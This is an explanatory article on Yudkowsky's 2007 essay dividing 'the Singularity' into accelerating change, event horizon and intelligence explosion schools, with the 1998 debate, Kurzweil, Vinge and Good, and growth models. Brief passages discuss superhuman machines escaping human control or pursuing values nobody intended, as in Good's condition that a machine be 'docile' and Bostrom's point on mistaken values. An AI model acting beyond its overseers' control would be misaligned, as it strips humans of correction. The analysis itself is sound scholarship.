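# Yudkowsky's "Three Major Singularity Schools": accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion

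## The 2007 essay and the debate behind it

"Three Major Singularity Schools" is a one-page essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), on the meaning of "the Singularity". Writers on the future use the term for a predicted break in history that technology would cause, above all by creating minds smarter than human ones. Yudkowsky argued that the term had come to name three separate theses: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. MIRI, a research nonprofit he helped found, published the essay on its blog in 2007, and Yudkowsky keeps a copy on his own website.

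In 2007 the nonprofit still had its original name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky, its best-known thinker, was self-taught and had never attended college, according to Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The institute's name described its purpose. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* had listed the technologies, money and work needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to do the job; a later note in the document dates the institute's creation to July 2000. By 2007 the institute emphasized safety. Ronald Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, described its chief goal as making sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. The institute's website defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human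 intelligence", so anyone who took the word to mean ever-faster gadgets would have misunderstood the institute's purpose. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg quoted this definition in *An overview of models of technological singularity* in 2010.

### The Summit and the blog post

Yudkowsky presented his division at the Singularity Summit, which the institute held on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Tyler Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, had advertised tickets priced at $50 to draw a large crowd. Attendance is uncertain. Bailey estimated it at about 600, while Omohundro (2007), who spoke there and sat on the institute's advisory board, put it at about 1,000 in *The Singularity Summit 2007*.

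Bailey's report appeared in the magazine *Reason* on 11 September. By his account, Yudkowsky traced the idea to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who had found that he could not write convincingly about a future with greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky then described two other schools. The best-known "Accelerationist" was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the idea of an intelligence explosion went back to the mathematician I. J. Good. To suggest how far such an explosion might go, Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine a brain running a million times faster than a human one, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

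Another exchange at the Summit shows why someone might want to distinguish the schools. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, doubted that everything was speeding up, noting that world economic output had grown by a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century. Kurzweil answered that his projections generally concerned information technology. Their dispute was about accelerating change, and resolving it would not have settled whether a machine could improve its own intelligence.

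The essay followed three weeks later, on 30 September according to MIRI's blog archive. Yudkowsky opened by observing that discussions of the Singularity "seem to be splitting up" into three schools. He cited no book or article by any of the people he named.

### The three schools

For each school Yudkowsky gave a core claim, which is modest, and a strong claim, which is ambitious. The table condenses his wording.

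| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Named advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. People expect about as much change as they have lived through, and the recent past misleads them. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential. Forecasters can therefore date new technologies, AI among them, with fair precision. | Ray Kurzweil, Alvin Toffler (with a question mark), John Smart |
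| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do. The future after its creation is therefore absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology. Technology that creates smarter minds closes a loop, because those minds can create smarter ones still. | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. The process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

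The strong form of the event horizon rests on a chess analogy. As Yudkowsky put it, a person who could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have to play at its level. By the same reasoning, anyone who could predict a superhuman mind would already have one.

Yudkowsky explained the intelligence explosion with an analogy from nuclear physics. In a lump of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others, and whether the chain reaction grows or dies out depends on the average number of further splittings each one causes. For intelligence, the multiplication factor, k, is the number of further improvements of similar size that one improvement makes possible. With k at 0.9, a single improvement leads to nine more in total and the chain dies out. With k above 1, the chain grows until something outside it gets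 in the way, which Yudkowsky labelled "FOOM". Under this strong claim, progress would also move from the timescale of human neurons to that of transistors, so each round of improvement would take far less time. The ascent need not follow a smooth exponential curve, which distinguishes this claim from the strong form of accelerating change.

Yudkowsky listed himself alongside Good as an advocate of the intelligence explosion school, and he wrote for an institute whose work depended on such an explosion being a serious possibility. His involvement is no reason to reject the division, but it does affect how much weight to give his descriptions of the two rival schools.

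### Distinct, supporting, contradicting

Yudkowsky's main point is that the three core claims support each other, while the three strong claims "tend to contradict each other".

Yudkowsky did not explain how the core claims support one another, but the reasoning is easy enough to reconstruct. If technology is speeding up, technologies that improve on human intelligence should arrive sooner than people expect, which makes the other two core claims more pressing. If smarter minds build still smarter minds, the future is more likely to differ in kind from the past. The claims also overlap. The event horizon's core claim includes the prediction that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the intelligence explosion's core claim is about what would follow if that happened.

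Yudkowsky gave one example of the contradictions. A forecaster who extends Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the world of 2099 contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which holds that nobody can outguess a mind smarter than their own. The forecast also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, which holds that progress would by then be running faster than the old curve. The example covers two of the three possible pairs. Yudkowsky offered nothing on the third, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, and his phrase "tend to" leaves room for exceptions.

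Yudkowsky's essay calls the three schools "logically distinct". Readers can easily take the essay to mean that the schools are independent, but it does not use that word, and one distinct claim may still follow from another. For example, that a figure is a square and that it is a rectangle are distinct claims, yet the first implies the second. At the Summit, as Bailey quotes him, Yudkowsky went further and said that the schools "don't imply each other or require each other". On this wording, a person can accept any one school and reject either of the others without inconsistency.

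Even the talk's wording falls short of full logical independence, which would require every combination of true and false among the three claims to be possible. Claims that contradict each other cannot all be true, even though none implies another, so the strong claims could meet the talk's standard without being independent. The core claims are not statistically independent either if they support each other, because evidence for one then raises the probability of the others.

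Bailey did not mention the split between core and strong claims or any contradiction between the schools. His article is a short account of a two-day conference, so he may have left them out. The essay is the only firm source for both.

### What counts as a school

Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste". He also wanted to keep other definitions out, so he proposed that a school of thought, or even a thesis, needs "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition". It must have premises and a conclusion that goes beyond them. Accelerating change meets this test because its premise is that technology feeds on itself and its conclusion is that the recent past is a poor guide to the future.

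The definition Yudkowsky rejected came from the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists who debated life extension, nanotechnology and AI on an email list in the 1990s. An old Extropian FAQ defined the Singularity as the "Inflection Point", the time when technological development is at its fastest, just before it begins to slow. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition and what followed from it, and found no answer.

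As a criticism of the Extropians' wording this is fair. The idea itself can do better. Sandberg later supplied an argument for it: if there is only a finite stock of useful facts about nature, each discovery makes the next one harder to find. He wrote this as a logistic equation,

X′(t) = r(K − X(t))X(t),

where X is knowledge, K the upper limit of what anyone can know and r a growth rate. Knowledge at first grows almost exponentially, then levels off towards K, and it grows fastest when X reaches half of K. Here are premises, and a conclusion with consequences for anyone alive at the midpoint. So the test removes a bare definition, but it does not show that only three schools can exist. It is also awkward for the institute's own website. "The technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" is a definition too, and becomes a thesis only when someone adds a claim about what that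 creation would lead to.

Yudkowsky added a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", as a joke about careless readers. It is what someone takes away from a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity without absorbing any of the three theses: some crazy nerds believe that an unspecified huge nerd thing is about to happen, and it is all "geek religion". In the joke, the religious comparison comes from people who know nothing about the subject, but well-informed participants had made it years earlier. The philosopher Max More, a leading Extropian, wrote in 1998 that the Singularity idea combined technological excitement with the essence of Christian apocalyptic hopes, and that its appeal was a reason to examine it critically.

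The essay ends with the claim that the event horizon is the original meaning of "singularity" because Vinge coined the word. This oversimplifies the history. Sandberg quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress "approaching some essential singularity" in human history.

### The debate of 1998

More's remark comes from an online debate in which several people had already tried to separate the different meanings of the word. The economist Robin Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to examine any one topic properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion ran on the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Good was invited but did not comment. Sandberg,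 Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took part.

Bostrom began by observing that different authors used "the singularity" for different things, and that sometimes a single author did. He separated three:

- **Verticality:** a time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** a time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

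Bostrom wrote that Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but that it was unclear whether all three were part of the definition. He asked whether, if Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability did not, there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge had been wrong about. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question that was still worth clearing up. He doubted Unpredictability, which he thought was a very strong claim because it means that knowledge of the later world is impossible to get, not just hard to get. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer events. He thought some predictions were possible, for instance that a superintelligence would spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light, and that its makers' values would shape what it did.

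Sandberg had a different list, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported in his own contribution. It consisted of the Transcension, in which people become something unknowable through augmentation or uploading; the Inflexion Point, at which progress begins to slow; and the Prediction Horizon, the date after which events become too strange to foresee. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because it often ended discussion, much as an appeal to the will of God does. His list does not include a feedback loop of intelligence, but it does include a definition that Yudkowsky rejected in 2007.

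In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, Yudkowsky (1998) responded to Bostrom, Hanson and More and worked out an early form of the strong intelligence explosion. More had doubted that human-level AI would turn quickly into superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that a more intelligent AI can make its own code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. The AI stalls at what he called a bottleneck if the gains per round shrink away, but it passes a "Transcend Point" and keeps going if each gain is large enough to sustain the reaction. He conceded repeatedly that More could be right and that the stall might come at the human level. He called the process only an "Inflexion Point" if it did not end unimaginably far above human intelligence.

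Twelve years after the debate, Sandberg returned to the problem and listed nine meanings of "singularity". Three largely match those in Yudkowsky's essay: accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon. The other six are technology that speeds the development of better technology, the emergence of superintelligence, a transition to new forms of organisation, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, the inflexion point, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which few if any people thought plausible. Sandberg listed Yudkowsky under the intelligence explosion, but put the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, under the emergence of superintelligence.

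He drew three major groupings from the nine: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He wrote that Bostrom had "originally noted" them and that Yudkowsky had discussed them. Bostrom did come first, but his list and Yudkowsky's match only loosely. Bostrom's Superintelligence is an event, not a mechanism like Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion. His Verticality is extreme speed from any cause, so both a runaway AI and a long exponential trend would produce it, whereas Yudkowsky took care to separate the two.

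Yudkowsky mainly added the division of every school into a core claim and a strong claim, and said that the core claims agree while the strong ones conflict. Vinge had already drawn a similar distinction for his own school. Replying to critics in 1998, he separated a "mild form" of his claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different and harder to know, from a "strong version" on which it would be unknowable. He found the mild form very credible and still leaned towards the strong one, though he had been moving towards a more level-headed view for years. Yudkowsky lists only Vinge's name, without recording which of the two claims Vinge held or how firmly, and does the same for Kurzweil and Good.

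## What Kurzweil, Vinge and Good wrote

Kurzweil, Vinge and Good each made the argument that Yudkowsky's essay credits to them, but each also wrote things that belong to one of the other schools. The essay's label fits Vinge rather badly.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology is a form of evolution and that evolution speeds itself up. Each stage produces better methods for making the next stage, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. A technology that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more money and effort, which makes the growth rate itself rise.

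Progress in any single technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. Kurzweil argued that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, so that a series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. His main example was computing, which had moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. Using 49 machines from across the twentieth century, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy. Before 1950 that speed doubled every three years, by the 1960s every two years, and by 2000 about every year.

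He also offered a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on computing. Kurzweil assumed that better knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing in use:

V = aW and dW/dt = bNV,

where a and b are constants. Together these make the growth rate of knowledge abN. If spending is constant, knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and the result is what Kurzweil called double exponential growth. (The solution he printed contains a slip, since its growth rate rises only in a straight line, but his equations do lead to the result he described.) The growth in the growth rate thus comes entirely from rising spending.

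Kurzweil extrapolated from a curve fitted to twentieth-century data to predict that a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023, and of all human brains together around 2049. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, put the Singularity at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. The curve doesn't change shape in 2045, and a different threshold would have given a different year. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps his law of accelerating returns and the 2045 date, along with his older forecast of human-level AI by 2029.

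"Accelerating change" is a good label for all of this account of progress, but it leaves out what Kurzweil expected further along the curve. He explained that the recent past misleads people because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so they expect progress to continue at its current pace. Later, he imagined, there would be a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, and he reasoned that they would find ways to become more intelligent still. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) defined the Singularity by its pace of change, and in the next paragraph he coupled this with a "sudden explosion in machine intelligence". That is close to Good's idea, except that Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines and take part in the explosion.

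Kurzweil also extended his curve to the end of the century, far beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. Yudkowsky thought such forecasts were inconsistent with the other two strong claims. Kurzweil's reason was that, in his model, better computers already help to design their successors, so self-improvement is part of the trend. However, the model keeps a and b fixed even after machines replace people as the designers, and Yudkowsky expected that change to make progress outrun the old curve. The two men therefore disagreed about whether the historical trend already contains the feedback loop, which is hard to see if Kurzweil's school is treated as only about acceleration and Good's as only about feedback.

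### Norvig's objection

Norvig objected at the Summit that the world economy shows no such acceleration. He cited growth of 1.6 per cent a year, which is about the historical figure for output per person. Total output grew faster because the population also grew. According to Bailey, Norvig said that life expectancy had not accelerated either.

Kurzweil first replied that he was generally projecting information technology, which narrowed his claim. In 2001 he had written that the law applies to "all of technology", and he had found double exponential growth in the American economy of the 1990s. He also replied that GDP figures miss improvements in quality. Bailey illustrated this with an Apple II computer, which cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 dollars. In 2007 a far more capable iMac sold for $1,149. Kurzweil had made the same point in 2001, citing an estimate by the economists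 Peter Klenow and Mark Bils that better quality had been raising the value of existing goods by 1.5 per cent a year. He said official American inflation statistics allowed for only 0.5 per cent.

This second reply shows that growth was faster than the statistics suggest, but not that it was speeding up. Adding one percentage point to a steady 1.6 per cent gives a steady 2.6 per cent. To show acceleration, Kurzweil needed the error to have grown over the century, and his figures do not show that.

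Norvig's evidence is also limited, because it covers only a century, while Kurzweil's argument starts with the first living cells. In the 1998 debate, Hanson had observed that progress sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years until about a century ago, and that computers had since become enormously faster without much effect on the rate of growth. The very long record therefore supports Kurzweil better than the past century does.

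### Vinge's argument and the "event horizon"

The SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry reproduces a 2001 interview in which Vinge recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will go through a change that nobody can see into, just as nobody can see into the "knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole. He thought science-fiction writers had already met this problem, because they needed an intervening nuclear war to hold back progress if they wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead. His view is very close to the strong event horizon claim.

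Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave a fuller argument, in a paper for a NASA symposium:

1. Computer hardware has improved along a steady curve for decades. Largely for this reason, technology will probably produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, through AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biology.
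2. Progress will be much faster when greater intelligence drives it. It will include the creation of still more intelligent minds, in still less time.
3. The change will be comparable to the rise of humans among the animals. Natural selection tries out solutions in the world itself, while humans can try them in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines would widen the gap again.
4. At that point, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules."

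Vinge used all three of Yudkowsky's theses in one argument. Its first step relies on a technological trend, its second is an intelligence explosion, and its last is the event horizon. He quoted and praised Good's account of the explosion, but thought Good had missed its most disturbing consequence. Vinge argued that the machine Good described would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. In 1998, Bostrom had good grounds for reading Vinge as believing all three claims on Bostrom's own list. Vinge replied that one of them, extremely fast progress, was just a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

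Vinge twice described the essence of the Singularity, once as "the superhumanity" and once as "the intellectual runaway". Neither phrase refers to unpredictability. He also speculated freely about the world afterwards, including human extinction and minds that copy and merge parts of themselves. He wrote that the best guesses would come from thinking about "strong superhumanity", meaning a mind better than a human one in kind and not merely faster.

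Vinge's 1993 paper mentions neither event horizons nor black holes. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed this out after the *FAI FAQ draft*, posted there for comments, attributed the phrase "event horizon" to the paper. The black hole comes from Vinge's *Omni* article, where he wrote about its centre. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, from inside which no light or other signal can escape. Yudkowsky named the school after an image already in use. In 2001 Kurzweil mentioned and rejected the view that nobody can look past the Singularity's "event horizon". He wrote that he had found the far side hard to imagine in the 1980s, but after twenty years of thought he believed people could say meaningful things about it.

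By 2007 the strong claim was also a poor summary of Vinge's position. In conference slides, Vinge (2005) described what lies beyond the Singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which matches the core claim. He also distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, from a hard takeoff, in which it takes perhaps less than 100 hours. He cited Kurzweil's 2005 book for an example of a soft takeoff. He thought a hard takeoff was plausible, even likely, but found it very difficult to be optimistic about one.

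### Can anyone predict a smarter mind?

Yudkowsky supported the strong event horizon claim with the example of Deep Blue. Vinge did not make this argument in his 1993 paper, which mentions chess only in a proposal to let teams of people and computers enter tournaments. The first part of the argument is sound, since a weaker player who always knew Deep Blue's next move could play it. But the strong claim concludes that the whole future after the creation of a superhuman mind is unpredictable, and a person can predict things about a game other than its individual moves.

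In 2008 blog posts, Yudkowsky noted that someone who cannot foresee Kasparov's moves against a weak opponent can still be confident that Kasparov will win, because they know his goal and how good he is at achieving it. He later called this combination of uncertainty about the actions and confidence in the outcome "Vingean uncertainty".

This kind of prediction works only if the observer knows the goal. Bostrom's 1998 prediction, based on the values of a superintelligence's makers, also required this knowledge. He accepted that a serious mistake could give the machine values nobody intended. An observer unaware of the mistake would correctly expect the machine to achieve its goal but would be wrong about what that goal was.

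Hanson replied in 1998 that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking beyond a certain point. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He had come to find it more plausible that a superhuman mind might be much like a human one with extraordinarily good intuition. Its top level might be little deeper than a person's, but with vastly more processing underneath.

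At the Summit, Yudkowsky explained Vinge's view by saying that humans would be to a superintelligence as ants are to humans. Hal Finney, who took part in the 1998 discussion, had already answered a similar comparison. He wrote that insects understand nothing of human thought, yet a butterfly that avoids large animals has a good enough model of people for its own purposes. By the same reasoning, humans might predict a few simple things about a superintelligence even if most of its thinking remained beyond them. This is enough to refute the word "absolutely" in the strong claim, but not the core claim.

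### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could build others better than itself. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

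Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine is better than any human at designing machines, each improvement to its own design may be harder than the last. Good reached the conclusion of Yudkowsky's strong claim from little more than the premises of the core claim. He left out the condition that Yudkowsky includes in the strong claim, a multiplication factor k above 1.

Good's explosion also begins with a superintelligence, a machine that already far surpasses every human, whereas in Yudkowsky's strong claim the explosion produces the superintelligence. An earlier statement by Good is closer to Yudkowsky's. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traced the idea to 1959. In a lecture that year, Good required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one, and said that an explosion would then "clearly" occur.

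"Intelligence explosion" is Good's own phrase and the label suits him well, but he also came near the event horizon thesis. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry. He would not predict how its successors would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them all: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Yudkowsky himself did not always distinguish between the three authors' ideas. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper from his institute, he, Salamon and colleagues described Good's intelligence explosion and added that later authors had called it "the Singularity", citing Kurzweil and Vinge.

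### Who coined the word

Ulam's 1958 tribute to von Neumann is evidence against Yudkowsky's claims, at the end of the 2007 essay, that Vinge coined the word "singularity" and that the event horizon is its original meaning. Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". The cause here is accelerating change, and the result is a break in history somewhat like an event horizon. Ulam does not mention any smarter-than-human mind in that sentence.

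Von Neumann had used "singularity" for a break in human history at least 25 years before Vinge did. Vinge acknowledged this. He quoted the passage in his 1993 paper and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. In the interview that the SF Dictionary reproduces, Vinge said that they both expected the situation to become unknowable, but that for him the fundamental reason was the creation of something smarter than human. Vinge can take credit for tying the word to superhuman intelligence and, if his memory of the 1982 panel is correct, for the phrase "technological singularity".

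Yudkowsky's labels therefore describe Kurzweil, Vinge and Good only loosely, but this does not make any of the three theses false. Vinge's move towards "less knowable" is not evidence that a world with superhuman intelligence would be predictable, and an intelligence explosion could happen even though Good gave too little reason to be sure of one.

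## Are the three claims independent? Arguments and growth models

At the Summit, Yudkowsky said that the three schools neither imply nor require each other. One way to test this is to describe a world in which one core claim is true and another is false. The world only has to be consistent, not likely, so the test can show that two claims are distinct but not how probable either is.

### Worlds where the core claims come apart

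Hanson described a world that accelerates without any mind smarter than an existing human. In 1998 he modelled an economy that runs software copies of scanned human brains, known as emulations. According to Yudkowsky's summary in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), people in this economy can freely turn computers into skilled workers by running more copies, and world output ends up doubling in months. At growth of 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

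Smarter minds could also arrive without any acceleration. In what Sandberg called a "linear takeover", human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt, from a very low start and eventually passes the human level. People might be shocked even though progress hasn't sped up, because they notice differences in intelligence much more easily near their own level. The future may well become different in kind, as the event horizon's core claim predicts, but the machines' greater intelligence doesn't speed up their own improvement, since their growth rate b stays the same after they overtake humans.

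Alternatively, technology might accelerate until it produced a machine somewhat smarter than any human, and the machine might then find its own design too hard to improve. Accelerating change and the event horizon would then hold, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

The intelligence explosion's core claim can also be true without the event horizon's, because Yudkowsky worded it as a conditional: if technology can create minds smarter than the smartest humans, a feedback loop starts. That could be true even if nobody created such a mind for a thousand years. The event horizon's core claim, that technology will "shortly" improve on human intelligence, would then be false. The intelligence explosion is harder to separate from accelerating change, because smarter minds building smarter minds is a case of technology feeding on itself. One claim can be true without the other only if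 technology progressed steadily in the past, or if the loop never starts.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that the core claims are distinct, but they are not statistically independent. A future different in kind and a working loop of self-improvement both depend on the arrival of smarter-than-human minds. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such minds arriving this century is 50 per cent. If they arrive, suppose a future different in kind has an 80 per cent chance and a loop has a 60 per cent chance, each unaffected by the other. The overall chances are then 40 per cent for the new kind of future and 30 per cent for the loop. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives a 12 per cent chance of both, but the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 24 per cent.

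### Eden's combined definition

Some writers think the ideas should not be separated. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, Eden (2016) concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Eden compared discontinuity to a black hole's event horizon and counted growth in intelligence as a form of acceleration.

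This fits Kurzweil and Vinge, who each combined ideas from several schools, and it is consistent because the core claims are compatible. But it leaves out scenarios with only some of the features. Hanson's emulation economy has no superintelligence and so would not be a singularity, although Eden names Hanson among the people who developed the idea. Eden also discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. He sees no reason to think that superintelligence is a more important step, on a cosmic scale, than earlier increases in complexity. His position is consistent, so an argument for acceleration and superintelligence does not by itself establish a break in history.

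### The strong claims, pair by pair

In Yudkowsky's example, a forecaster extends Moore's Law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Suppose the AI arrives in 2045, the year Kurzweil chose for the Singularity, and computing speed doubles every two years. The forecaster would then predict 27 doublings between 2045 and 2099, which would make computers about 134 million times as fast.

If the strong intelligence explosion claim is right, this forecast is far too low. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a toy model, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1985, that illustrates why. In the model, AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and all 27 take less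 than four years. Computers would reach the forecaster's 2099 speed before 2049. The forecaster could avoid this conflict by choosing a steeper curve, because the strong form of accelerating change requires smooth curves but only "typically" exponential ones.

A steeper curve would still conflict with the event horizon claim. If the future after smarter-than-human AI is absolutely unpredictable, a forecaster has no grounds for any figure, even one that turns out to be right.

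Yudkowsky did not give an argument that the event horizon and the intelligence explosion conflict, but there is a short one. According to the strong intelligence explosion claim, smarter-than-human minds will improve themselves rapidly until they become superintelligent. If the period after their creation is absolutely unpredictable, as in the strong event horizon claim, nobody can know that this ascent will be rapid or that it will happen at all.

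This conflict is weaker than a contradiction, because a rapid ascent could happen even if nobody could have foreseen it. Asserting both claims is like saying "It will rain tomorrow, and nobody can know whether it will." Both halves may be true, but nobody could have good reason to assert them together. Removing the word "absolutely" resolves the problem, since an observer might then predict the general direction of the ascent without predicting what the machines would do.

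A more cautious forecaster could extend the curve only to the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, as Vinge did with the hardware trend in 1993. Stopping there removes both conflicts in Yudkowsky's example, though the forecast can still go wrong earlier if AI below the human level speeds up research enough to change the trend. It doesn't resolve the conflict between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, which doesn't involve Moore's Law. Yudkowsky's "tend to contradict" is therefore about right, because the conflicts are real but most of them depend on how far a forecaster extends the curve or how literally someone takes the word "absolutely".

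### How growth depends on returns

A simple equation shows what separates steady acceleration from an explosion. Sandberg discussed models in which knowledge, X, grows as

X′(t) = gX(t)^φ,

where X′ is the rate of growth, g is a positive constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. The table sets g to 1 and starts with X at 1.

| φ | Solution | X at t = 0.9 | X at t = 0.99 | Percentage growth rate |
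|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | (1 + t/2)² | 2.10 | 2.24 | Falls |
| 1 | e^t | 2.46 | 2.69 | Stays constant |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | 100 | Rises |

Growth is exponential when φ is 1 and slower than exponential when φ is below 1. When φ is above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite time, which is t = 1 in the last row. The amount gained per year keeps rising for every φ above 0, so the core claim of accelerating change requires only modest returns. The strong intelligence explosion looks more like the case with φ above 1. But the equation can equally describe an economy without smarter minds, such as one in which a larger population produces more inventions, which support a still larger population.

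Nothing real becomes infinite in this way. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) recalls a 1960 model in which continued growth would have made the world's population infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead. Some economists have rejected φ above 1 because it implies infinite growth, but Sandberg objected that a model may describe growth well for a time and then break down as other factors take over.

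### The multiplication factor and generation time

Yudkowsky's condition for the strong intelligence explosion was a multiplication factor, k, above 1. With k at 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 of another, then 0.81, and so on. Including the original, the total is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If k is 1.1, the total improvement grows without limit. The fiftieth round brings 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as much improvement as the one that started the chain. But fifty rounds could take a week or a century with the same k.

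In his 2013 paper Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Its k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The reaction grew this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late, when fragments of split atoms decayed. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons, those released immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

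At that value of k, doubling takes about 1,156 generations in either case. A generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average in Fermi's reactor, but would have lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second with prompt neutrons alone, so the same k would have produced growth about 1,200 times faster. Yudkowsky stressed that he was not claiming intelligence behaves like uranium. He also pointed out that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate when the reaction would sustain itself, while nobody has a comparable understanding of how AI improves.

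For AI, the generation time is how long one round of the improvement loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the research group Forethought, proves that when improvement comes in separate rounds, AI capability can grow to infinity in finite time only if it has no upper limit and the generation times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the second condition because they add up to 1, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. If each round takes at least some fixed minimum time, such growth is impossible however large the gains per round are. The equation with φ above 1 does produce such growth because it lets every gain take effect instantly.

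This doesn't refute the strong intelligence explosion claim, which requires a rapid rise to superintelligence but not to infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity as the normal case. In one plausible course, growth starts out exponential at human speed and accelerates as automation shortens the generation time. Once the generation time can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off.

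The generation time depends on which part of AI development machines take over. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguished three cases and estimated the chance that progress in each would accelerate after full automation, meaning each advance of a given size would come sooner than the last. Their estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

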